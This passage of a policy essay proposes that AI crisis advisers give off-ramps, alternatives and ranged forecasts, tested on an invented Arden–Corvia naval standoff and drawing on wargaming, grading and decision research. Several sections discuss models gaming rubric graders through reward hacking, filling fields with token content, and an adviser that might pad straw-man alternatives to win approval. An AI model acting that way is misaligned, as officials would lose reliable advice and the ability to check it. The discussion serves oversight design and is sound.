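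The country a model plays also affects its behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* cites a study in which models behaved most aggressively when they played the United States. If a rival government used such a model to predict American behaviour, it might prepare for an attack that nobody in Washington was planning. Payne's models also badly misjudged their opponents near deadlines, and those opponents were other models playing invented leaders. No published test seems to compare a model's portrayal of a real leader with what that leader later did in a crisis. Until one does, officials should use role-play to find responses they may have missed, not to estimate how likely each response is.

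### From ordinary questions to rare crises

Skill at ordinary forecasting carries over only partly to rare events. In Lee and colleagues' city simulator, generally more capable models were also better at forecasting events with a true probability of 5% or less, such as some disasters. In the strategy game, the link was much weaker. Every model overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city simulator, these events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so an AI adviser that reasons for longer may do better.

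Overestimating the risk of a ruinous reply can change the decision. On the numbers above, the threat against the freighter is worth making if the true risk is 1.5%, but an adviser that reports 15% will talk the official out of it. Payne's models made the opposite mistake near deadlines, so a government can't correct the problem by dividing every alarming forecast by ten.

The Brier score is also poor at detecting such errors. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 0% averages 0.0100 and one who correctly says 1% averages 0.0099. The scores are almost the same, although only the second forecaster warned that the event could happen. For this reason, Lee and colleagues scored rare events with a logarithmic measure, which heavily penalises forecasts close to zero when the event does happen.

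Real crises are too few to show whether an adviser's estimates of the worst risks are accurate. Suppose an adviser puts the risk of a ruinous reply at 5% in each of ten crises, and none occurs. That would happen 60% of the time if the adviser were right, but also 11% of the time if the true risk were 20%. A government can learn faster by scoring smaller predictions, such as whether the rival will recall its ambassador by Friday. It could then at least identify an adviser that does not understand the rival, though an adviser that scores well could still be wrong about war.

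### False precision

Some would rather an adviser gave no number, because it may have little reason to prefer 15% to 5% or 30%, and officials may trust the figure more than it deserves. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this worry on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received vague wording. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

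That study looked at numbers from human analysts, and officials may treat an AI's numbers differently. Still, without a forecast, the official's own guess about how the rival will respond stays hidden.

A wrong forecast is worse than none when it displaces better knowledge, for example if the ambassador thinks the rival's leader will fight but the adviser's "5%" ends the discussion. The adviser should therefore give its forecast as a range, with its main source. The range should be at least as wide as the spread of the adviser's answers when an official asks the same question repeatedly, since models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark often contradicted themselves from one run to the next. Asking several well-chosen models could also help. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of the best ten.

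For the threat against the freighter, the adviser's honest estimate of the risk of a ruinous reply might be 5% to 25%. Because that range includes the break-even point of 9%, the adviser does not know whether the threat is worth making, and it should tell the official so. If it had used a single estimate of 8%, it would have recommended the threat.

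## A complete recommendation and how to check it

The freighter example introduced the four duties one at a time, but a minister would receive them together on one page and have to make a decision.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Arden and Corvia, both claim a strait. At dawn the Corvian coastguard seized an Ardenian patrol boat with nine sailors aboard and took it to Gull Island, in the middle of the strait. Arden's intelligence service expects Corvia to move the sailors to the mainland for trial at 18:00 tomorrow. Arden's defence minister tells the AI crisis adviser that the aim is to get the crew home, and that losing the boat is tolerable but war is not. The adviser's reply, invented for this example, is below.

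### The full page

| Entry | Advice at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| Recommended action | Tonight, station two frigates between Gull Island and the mainland, so that Corvia cannot easily move the crew. They must not board or fire first. Send the offer below before they sail. |
| Exit for Corvia | Corvia hands the crew to a neutral ship and says it rescued sailors with engine trouble, which the boat did report at 05:10. If they accept, we will recall the frigates within six hours and seek no compensation. Both claims to the strait stay as they are. (Foreign minister to confirm.) |
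| Milder option for us | Make the same offer, but keep the frigates in port and stop our patrols for 72 hours. |
| Closed by acting | We can no longer treat this as a coastguard matter. Once the frigates arrive, a release will look forced. |
| Closed by waiting | After 18:00 tomorrow we cannot keep the crew out of a mainland jail. Once a court charges them, Corvia's leader would have to pardon them. |
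| How Corvia may read it | As the start of a blockade, because we closed this channel for an exercise in March. |
| Worst plausible result | Shots lead to missile strikes on ships: 1%, as part of the 4% below. |
| What would change this | If a Corvian warship leaves port, the risk of shots rises to 10%. |

| Our move | Crew home within a week, no shots | Crew still held, no shots | Shots fired |
|---|---|---|---|
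| Frigates and offer | 70% | 26% | 4% (range 2–10%) |
| Offer only, patrols stopped | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Wait, patrols continue | 15% | 83% | 2% |

Sending the frigates as well as the offer raises the chance of getting the crew home by 25 percentage points and the risk of shots by 3. This is worth doing only if shots would be less than about eight times as bad as the crew's return would be good (25 ÷ 3). If the risk of shots is really 10%, and the crew's chances are unchanged, the limit falls to less than three times. A minister who mainly wants to avoid a war could reasonably choose the milder option after reading this page.

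Real seizures offer a rough check on the 70%. Iran freed eight British servicemen after three days in 2004 and ten American sailors after 15 hours in 2016, while China held the 24-member crew of an American spy plane for more than a week in 2001. But three cases are compatible with almost any forecast, and only the Chinese case involved two nuclear-armed states.

### The token page

The next table gives a token version of the same advice.

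| Entry | Token text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | "Station two frigates off Gull Island tonight." | It sets no limits on the use of force and does not send an offer first. |
| Exit for Corvia | "Corvia can release the crew at any time." | This only repeats the demand. Corvia gets nothing in return, and its leader has nothing to say at home. |
| Milder option for us | "Issue a protest and accept the loss of the crew." | No minister would choose it, so the frigates look like the only serious option. |
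| Closed by acting | "Some diplomatic options may become harder." | It names no option, so nobody can try to protect one. |
| Closed by waiting | "Delay would signal weakness." | This is an argument for the frigates. It leaves out the 18:00 deadline. |
| Forecast | "Corvia will probably back down (70%). Escalation cannot be ruled out." | It leaves 30% unexplained and gives no figures for the other two choices. |

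Every field on the token page is filled in, and nothing on the page is clearly false. A quick test is whether an entry would fit a different crisis unchanged. "Some diplomatic options may become harder" would fit almost any crisis, while the engine trouble at 05:10 fits only this one. An entry can pass this test and still be bad. An exit that required Corvia to give up its claim to the strait would be specific, but it fails the conditions for an off-ramp because Corvia would probably rather fight.

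### Instructions and training

The easiest way to enforce the duties is to write them into the model's standing instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* showed that instructions affect what models choose. But a crisis conversation may run for days, and models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" and then asked 50 questions in a row. With a single rule, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first answer and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the rules were added one at a time. Most of the models were open, some were quite small, and the rules concerned form and style. The results may still be relevant here because the four duties also require a model to follow several rules at once.

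Larger models do better over shorter conversations, but their results vary. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models over conversations of up to 12 turns. The best model followed the rule and answered the question every time, and the worst did so 62.4% of the time. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the rule it had just broken. An official therefore learns little by asking the adviser whether it remembers the duties. It would be safer for the software to repeat the duties with every request.

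Repeating the instruction should prevent most accidental omissions. It won't prevent token entries, which comply with the instruction as written.

Training could make the habit more durable, so that the adviser includes an exit without being asked. But the adviser could also learn to satisfy whoever grades it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with another model grading each answer against a checklist. In medicine, even with a strong grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

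About 90% of the weight in those checklists rewarded answers for including something. A checklist item such as "Is there an off-ramp?" has the same weakness, and an adviser trained on it might learn to write longer answers that list five poor exits. Trainers could also deduct marks for faults, such as an exit that only repeats the demand. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such penalties but did not test them. A government that buys its model from a vendor may also be unable to retrain it.

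### A form that rejects blank fields

Software can also force the model to fill in a fixed form. In constrained decoding, the software blocks any next word or symbol that would break the form, so the model cannot skip a field. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this on five small models. All of their outputs had a valid structure with constrained decoding, compared with 78.6% to 100% without it, depending on the model.

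Models sometimes filled required fields with empty content. One had to write an email and entered "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body, which the form accepted. Another task called for two actions, but the form required only one, and the model supplied one. A crisis form should therefore have a separate field for each required item, because a single "alternatives" field would accept a milder option with no off-ramp. Ordinary software can check that the probabilities add up to 100%, which would catch the 30% missing from the token page.

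Researchers have worried that requiring models to answer in a fixed format makes them reason less well. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared forced and free answers from open models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and the format stayed the same, enforcing the format did no harm and often helped. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in the prompts.

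Blocking answers that break the required format can make a correct answer more likely. In the simplest case, suppose a model would answer correctly 60% of the time, give a wrong answer in the right format 20% of the time, and break the format 20% of the time. Blocking the answers that break the format raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%.

This works only if the form accepts "none found", with a reason, as an entry. Sometimes the model will find no exit that Corvia would accept, and requiring one would force it to make one up. A human should review every "none found" entry.

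The form should also be short. In *ExtractBench* (2026), GPT-5 had to extract data from credit agreements into a large form. Its pass rate was 86.9% when the prompt described the form and 70.0% when the software enforced it. A one-page form with about ten fields is much simpler, so enforcing it would probably lower the pass rate less.

### Models and people as graders

A second model or a person has to read the recommendation to catch a token off-ramp. Models can grade well when they have detailed criteria. *SecRespond* (2026) used three models to grade how well AI agents dealt with computer break-ins, and the models' scores correlated at 0.96 with a human security expert's.

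Judging whether a foreign leader could accept an exit is more subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models graded answers to questions about culture. They agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other on answer quality, but 58% and 66% as well on two more subjective scales. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people, so adding a second and third model as graders may provide less reassurance than it seems to.

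High agreement with experts can also mislead. If 80% of exits are acceptable, a grader that passes every page will agree with an expert 80% of the time and never catch a bad exit. Cohen's kappa, a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance, gives this grader a score of 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders and found that 85% agreement with people on one popular test corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best model reached 0.875. Two of the models gave almost the same verdicts each time but were biased by the order of the answers. Length barely affected any of the 21, so a padded page should not win just for being long.

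The graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit for entries that met only part of a criterion, for points that an answer implied but never stated, and for text that was merely on topic. The token exit, "Corvia can release the crew at any time," could earn credit for its topic alone. Narrow questions should help. For example, the token exit clearly fails the question "Does the entry state what Arden will do if Corvia accepts?"

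Models may be worse at grading text that other models wrote. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a model could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed this test for answers written by people but failed it for answers written by models, which is the kind of text an AI adviser produces. The study's human reviewers also disagreed with each other, by an average of 23.9 points on the same answer.

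The best human reviewer would be someone who knows Corvia's leader and can judge whether the rescue story would work there. Few such people are available, especially at two in the morning, so it makes sense to use the form to catch blanks and the second model to catch obvious token entries, and to save the human's time for judging the exit. The reviewer should not be the person who proposed the frigates.

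### What should trigger the duties

The minister asked for advice, so the duties plainly applied. But officials often ask only for analysis. One might ask how fast a helicopter can reach Gull Island, then which radar covers the anchorage, then how many guards are on the quay. Together, the answers make up most of a plan for a rescue raid. If the duties applied only when an official asked for a recommendation, the adviser could help plan the raid without mentioning an exit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways found a similar gap in the Pentagon's autonomy directive.

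Applying the duties to every answer would not work either. If officials receive an off-ramp even when they ask a simple factual question, such as the time of high tide, they will soon stop reading off-ramps.

It would be better to attach the duties to the crisis than to each question. When an official opens a file on a dispute with another state, the adviser would write one full page and keep it up to date. Later requests in that file would then fall under three rules:

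1. A factual answer needs no new page, but the adviser adds a line if the facts change a deadline or a forecast.
2. Any answer that ranks or compares actions counts as a recommendation. "Which option is most likely to free the crew?" is a request for advice, whatever the official calls it.
3. Before drafting one step of a plan, the adviser checks the page against that step. If the frigates' orders now allow warning shots, the 4% is out of date.

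The model should not decide whether the duties apply. In the tests by Zhu and Yuan, models did slightly worse on conditional rules than on any other kind. Ordinary software could block the release of draft orders from any file that has no page. An official could still avoid the duties by never opening a file, so any request about another state's armed forces might open one automatically, though this would create some unnecessary pages.

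### A trial with officials

None of these checks can show whether the requirement improves decisions. Officials would have to play through the same simulated crisis with different versions of the page to test that.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a useful precedent. In 2023, CSIS randomly divided 29 people with long national security experience into two groups and gave them the same crisis between invented nuclear powers. The groups' briefing packets differed only in the estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The rival followed a script and escalated no matter what the players did. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly.

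A trial of the requirement should copy the random assignment and the matching packets, but it would need many more players. With about 15 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 45 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To detect a fall in shooting from 50% of games to 30%, it would need roughly 90 games in each group. Each official or team should play separately, because people who discuss the crisis together influence one another.

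Regional experts should play Corvia, because a scripted rival could never accept an exit. They should see only Arden's moves and messages. In half the games, their secret instructions would let them release the crew if they could save face. In the other half, they would intend to keep the crew whatever Arden offered. Without those harder games, the trial would reward officials for making offers to a rival that always accepts.

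The trial needs three groups, all with the same recommended action. One would get the bare recommendation with its reasons, one the full page and one the token page. If the token page works as well as the full one, the quality of the entries doesn't matter much. The organisers should write all the pages in advance, since League and Dawson warn that vendors may update a model during a study. They also note that wargames push players to act more than real crises do. That bias affects every group, so differences between groups are more informative than the amount of fighting in any one of them.

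Experts would then grade the exits that officials actually offered Corvia, all retyped in the same format, without knowing which page the officials had seen. They cannot grade the pages themselves blind, because the bare page has no exit on it. Several experts should grade each offer, given how much the German legal reviewers disagreed. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from a national security institute at George Mason University, is a partial precedent. In it, NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary, and Russia specialists who had not taken part helped judge whether it behaved plausibly.

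### Results that would count against the requirement

The organisers should write down before the first game which results would count as failure:

| Measure | What to record | Result against the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Whether anyone fires, and the most forceful step each side takes | The full page does no better than the bare one |
| Aims achieved | Whether the crew gets home and Arden keeps its claim | Fewer crews get home |
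| Decision time | Time from reading the page to giving an order | More officials miss the 18:00 deadline |
| Forecast accuracy | Brier scores for officials' own forecasts of Corvia's next move | Officials with the full page forecast no better |
| Quality of exits | The experts' grades | The offers are no better |

A slower decision is not a failure in itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, notes that AI that slows decisions could make a government lose the initiative but could also help leaders question their assumptions. Ten extra minutes would matter little in the strait unless they made Arden miss the deadline.

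The hardest result to interpret would be less shooting but fewer crews coming home. Some governments would accept that trade, so the organisers should ask officials beforehand how many failed rescues they would accept to prevent one exchange of fire. The trial could also miss a real drop in the share of crews who come home. If that share is about 60%, with 90 games in each group, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take more than 700 games in each group.

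Some of the games should include a recommendation that the other entries on the page show to be bad. For example, the page might recommend sending the frigates while listing a 40% risk of shots and showing that the offer alone is almost as likely to free the crew. If officials with the full page approved the frigates as often as officials with the bare page, they would not be using the forecast. If they approved them more often, the requirement would be harmful, probably because a thorough-looking page had made a bad plan easier to trust.

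## How decision-makers treat alternatives they are required to see

Nobody has yet run the proposed trial with officials, but researchers have studied how shoppers, presidents, doctors and public agencies responded to options they did not ask for.

### The pull of the middle option

Adding an option to a list can change how people choose among the options already there. In the compromise effect, an option gains support because it has become the middle one. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) tested this on 372 marketing students, who chose between products that traded one strength for another. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair within two years. When the other two on the list had more functions but broke down more often, 26% of students chose it. Other students saw a simpler, more reliable calculator in place of the most complex one, which put the 16-function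 model in the middle, and 48% chose it.

Simonson made 11 comparisons of this kind. On average, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

An option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. Simonson told the students that some of the products he described were unavailable. One battery's share rose from 40% to 66% when an unavailable battery made it the middle of three. In the dispute over the seized patrol boat, a plan to land marines on Gull Island could make sending two frigates look moderate, even if the minister would never order a landing.

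An inferior option can also make the option it resembles more popular, which researchers call the attraction effect. About 31% of Simonson's students chose a $1.90 six-pack of beer over a better one at $2.80. When he added a beer that was no better than the cheap one but cost 30 cents more, the cheap beer's share rose to 43%. An AI adviser could make its plan to "send the frigates with an offer" more appealing by listing "send the frigates without an offer" beside it. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected to justify their choices to the class, and ministers usually expect to justify theirs.

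Both effects have held up fairly well. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others, though the size of the effect varied widely with experimental design. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a robust attraction effect whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs.

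*Where are the context effects?* pooled 29,538 observations from 23 papers. An added option reliably changed the split of support between two existing options, but did much less to raise the favoured option's total share. If officials behave the same way, adding a harsh option would mostly take support from the mildest one.

Nearly all of this research is about shopping. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests and found that they were still rather unrealistic, mainly because the choices often had no economic consequences. Of the 15 effects reviewed, the compromise and attraction effects had the best support. A minister deciding whether to risk a gunfight will probably think harder than a student choosing a calculator. But the 2016 meta-analysis found that people favoured the middle option more strongly when the options differed in more respects and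 when they were not described in numbers, and both conditions are common in a crisis. These findings strengthen the case against requiring a harsher option alongside the milder one.

### Kissinger's second option

Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, writes in the memoir extracts in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation* that government departments prefer to give a president one policy to approve. He says that a department forced to offer a choice presents "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". According to Kissinger, a president who knew nothing could therefore keep every department happy by always picking the second of three options.

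These are token options, and they satisfy any rule that only requires a certain number of alternatives. Kissinger was not a neutral witness, though, because departmental papers that looked bad strengthened the case for giving his own staff more control. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House*, Nixon dreaded receiving a single compromise recommendation that he could only accept or reject. The White House therefore asked each agency for its recommendations, and Kissinger and his staff screened them before Nixon saw them.

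His complaint is still believable, because a department that wants its policy approved has little reason to write a good alternative. An AI adviser rewarded in training for getting its recommendations accepted could write the same kind of list.

### The option nobody expected Trump to choose

President Trump's decision to kill the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 may be a case of a president choosing an option that was meant to be rejected. A week earlier, a rocket attack in Iraq had killed an American contractor, and US officials blamed an Iranian-backed militia. Military officials gave Trump a list of responses, including strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and militia groups. According to *Qassem Soleimani death*, a New York Times story carried by Firstpost, the Pentagon "tacked on" killing Soleimani mainly to make the other options seem reasonable. The officials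 who had listed that option were stunned when Trump chose it.

The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) describes a similar case. A senior official said one briefing slide listed several possible next steps, including targeting Soleimani, and that Trump unexpectedly picked that one.

Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, who had a reason to distance themselves from a risky decision. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Times that some of its sources' characterisations were false. MSNBC reported that Defense Secretary Mark Esper presented the arguments for and against killing Soleimani and made clear that he favoured it.

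General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, published his account in 2024 as *I Carried Out the Strike That Killed Soleimani*, reprinted by Middle East Transparent as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran’s ruthless general*. He asked about a plan to strike Soleimani when he took command in March 2019, and his staff refined their options for months. After the rocket attack, he recommended hitting militia supply sites instead. He knew Trump was interested in Soleimani, so he also sent Esper a paper on how Iran might respond if the United States killed him. Milley then briefed Trump from a single slide and called McKenzie that evening with the order to strike Soleimani if he went to Iraq.

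McKenzie's staff had therefore prepared the option seriously, even if someone in Washington listed it for effect. His own position is a little unclear. He writes that he "did not recommend against" the strike, but *Former CENTCOM head's new book reflects on leading most active command*, by Schifrin and Sagalyn, reports that he told an interviewer he had recommended it. The accounts also disagree about timing. The Times reports that Trump chose the strike after watching protesters attack the US embassy in Baghdad, but in McKenzie's account the order came two days before the protests grew.

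At least some of the people who put killing Soleimani on Trump's list of options probably did not expect him to choose it. Brookings' *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* criticises listing a dramatic measure in the hope of pushing a president towards a middle course. An adviser should list an option only if the government would be willing to carry it out.

The case also shows why each option needs its own forecast. McKenzie expected Iran to respond, though probably not with an act of war. He writes that advisers were telling Trump that Iran would not retaliate, a view nobody at McKenzie's headquarters or in the intelligence community shared. Iran's retaliatory missile attack on a US base in Iraq left more than 100 American troops with brain injuries. McKenzie still thinks the strike was right and that it saved lives. But a president choosing from one slide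 could easily have missed a warning in a separate paper.

### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy as a remedy for weak alternatives in a 1972 article, *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. Officials who favour different policies argue for them in front of the president, and a neutral manager makes sure each side gets a proper hearing. George thought this would work only if the advocates had comparable influence, information and staff, the president took part, and there was enough time for debate. The manager also had to avoid pushing a policy, which would have been difficult for Kissinger.

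George based his proposal on historical cases, so it has no effect size. An AI adviser could help meet one of his conditions. If Arden's navy has 300 planners and its negotiating team has four, the adviser could do staff work that the negotiators cannot, such as drafting the offer and finding a neutral ship to collect the crew.

Devil's advocacy is easier to arrange, because it needs only one person to argue against the plan, whether or not that person believes the argument. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared it with seeking consensus in a 1986 experiment with groups of business students. Judges rated the recommendations from groups with a devil's advocate as better. The consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision, which could matter to a cabinet that has to keep working together.

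Sincere dissent seems to work better than a devil's advocate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had groups discuss compensation for an injured worker. Groups that included a person who really disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. The experiments measured ideas and did not show that the groups made better decisions.

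Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 managers and employees into groups of three and gave half the groups a devil's advocate. Members of some groups agreed from the start, while members of others did not. Groups tended to look for information that supported their first preference. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Calling someone a devil's advocate can also make sincere dissent easier to dismiss. George Ball, the under secretary of state, sincerely opposed escalating the Vietnam War. President Johnson called him the devil's advocate, which Ball later said was a way to explain his dissent to outsiders. James Thomson, who had worked in the government at the time, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball's colleagues felt good because "they had given a full hearing to the dovish option". Their use of his dissent was close to decision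 laundering.

The milder option on an AI adviser's page resembles assigned dissent, because everyone knows a rule requires it. If an official in the room actually prefers that option, that official should be the one to present it.

Decision-makers can also be prompted to question their own judgment. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People usually rate the study they agree with as the better one and become more convinced of their original view. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did not help. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. Similarly, in Elbaum and Panter's experiment with a language model, a specific instruction about de-escalation worked better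 than a general one about risk.

Asking why a figure might be wrong helps experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after hearing someone suggest either a high or a low price. The two groups' average estimates ended up about 1,000 marks apart. When the researchers also asked why the suggested price might be wrong, the gap fell to about 350 marks. An adviser's "70%" could influence a minister's own estimate in much the same way, so it would help to ask the minister why the figure might be wrong.

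Asking people for too many alternatives can make the alternatives seem less plausible. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people how a historical event might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten ways became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, probably because they found it hard to think of ten. An official who struggles to complete a long list of alternatives may likewise conclude that the recommended action is the only sensible one.

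### Over-trusting a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events the aid was set up to miss, while students with it noticed 59%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

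In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and this levelled off among people who knew more. A minister who has recently begun using an AI adviser might therefore need more protection against over-trusting it than one who has never used one.

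In a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which Probasco and colleagues cite, explanations made people more willing to accept a system's wrong recommendations. The study also tested something close to a required alternative by showing some participants reasons for the model's two most likely answers instead of only the first. These participants did no better than those who saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Showing a second answer next to the first may therefore achieve little on its own.

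Making people think before they see advice helps more than explaining the advice to them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so officials may well press for an adviser without such delays.

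Varying the number of alternatives may also help. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) gave people lists of possible answers that grew longer when the model was less certain. These people were more accurate than people given lists of a fixed length. In the strait, an AI adviser could offer one alternative when the facts are clear and three when Corvia's intentions are unclear. However, the experiment's tasks had correct answers, which a crisis may not have.

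The experiment most similar to this requirement comes from Chiang and colleagues (2024), who used a language model as a devil's advocate in groups receiving advice from another AI. When it argued against the AI's recommendation, groups became somewhat better at judging when to rely on that recommendation, without a substantial increase in workload. Assigned dissent may be weaker than sincere dissent but still useful when people trust an adviser too much, although the experiment did not involve officials or a crisis.

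### A law that requires alternatives

The closest legal precedent is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a highway, it must publish a statement describing the likely effects, the alternatives, and any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". These requirements resemble three of the four duties. The law has no equivalent of an off-ramp because there is no adversary.

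Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency can describe a better alternative and still reject it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents challenged a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. A lower court had ruled that the agency needed a full plan for reducing the harm to deer and air quality. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

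The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of north-eastern Utah. The agency's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it had not properly examined the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. The majority called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told courts to defer to agencies about how much detail to include.

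It is hard to establish whether the law has changed decisions. The Government Accountability Office (2014), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies kept little data on the law's costs or benefits. *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers by the political scientist Serge Taylor, found that the law gave the agencies' environmental specialists more influence. This was largely because outsiders could read the statements and sue, so a specialist could tell an engineer that a weak analysis would lose in court.

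In a 1997 review of the National Environmental Policy Act's first 25 years, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality credited the law with making agencies consider the environment, but found that they often began the review process too late, sometimes after they had effectively made the decision. The same problem would arise if officials asked an AI crisis adviser for its recommendation and alternatives only after the navy had prepared its frigates.

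The law also leads agencies to change some projects before anyone writes a full statement, because an agency can avoid writing one by altering its project until the remaining harm is no longer significant. For example, it might move a road away from a wetland and then publish a much shorter document. The burden of complying, more than the list of alternatives, gives the agency a reason to choose something less harmful.

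That burden can be large. The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, and a related review found that they averaged more than 600 pages. Court cases add to the delay. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permits, reviewed 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the permit. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for full statements and limited most of them to 150 pages.

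The law causes only part of the delay, since agencies also lack staff and change their plans. An AI adviser also wouldn't take years to describe an alternative. But statements became so long partly because agencies wrote them to survive lawsuits. If an inspector grades the adviser's pages, vendors will have a similar incentive to make them thorough at the expense of usefulness.

The larger difference is that nobody could sue over a secret recommendation. The specialists Taylor described were effective because they could remind colleagues that a judge outside the agency might review their work. Whoever reviews the off-ramp would need comparable power, such as the right to send back a recommendation with a token off-ramp before it reaches the minister.

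### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have extensive experience with required warnings because their software alerts doctors to possible drug errors. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings, especially unimportant ones.

Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined alerts for outpatients and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. A minister who rejects the milder option may also be right, so a high rejection rate alone would not show that officials were ignoring the milder options.

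Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a doctor about 30% less likely to accept any one of them. If the same rate applied to alternatives from an AI adviser, and an official had a 50% chance of seriously considering an alternative that appeared alone, the chance for each would fall to about 35% with two alternatives, 25% with three and 17% with four. Officials may not tire at the same rate as doctors, but they would probably also become less likely to consider each alternative as the number grew.

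Sorting drug alerts by severity makes doctors more likely to accept them. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug information. One sorted its alerts into three levels and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other showed every alert the same way. Doctors at the first hospital accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts, compared with 10% at the second. They also accepted all of the most serious alerts, compared with 34% at the second, but only because the first hospital's software would not let them continue otherwise.

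Blocking a doctor's order can do harm. In a trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), software stopped doctors from ordering a risky combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic unless they took an extra step. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the block. The trial ended early because four patients had to wait for treatment they needed. In the strait, software that held back the frigates' orders until someone had completed every field might make Arden miss the 18:00 deadline.

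### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect the requirement to fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that forcing one party to give another information before a decision, as with loan terms or medical consent forms, hardly ever works. Most people don't read the forms, and many who do can't use what they learn. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends almost nobody. When it fails, they require more of it, which leaves people with less attention for each form.

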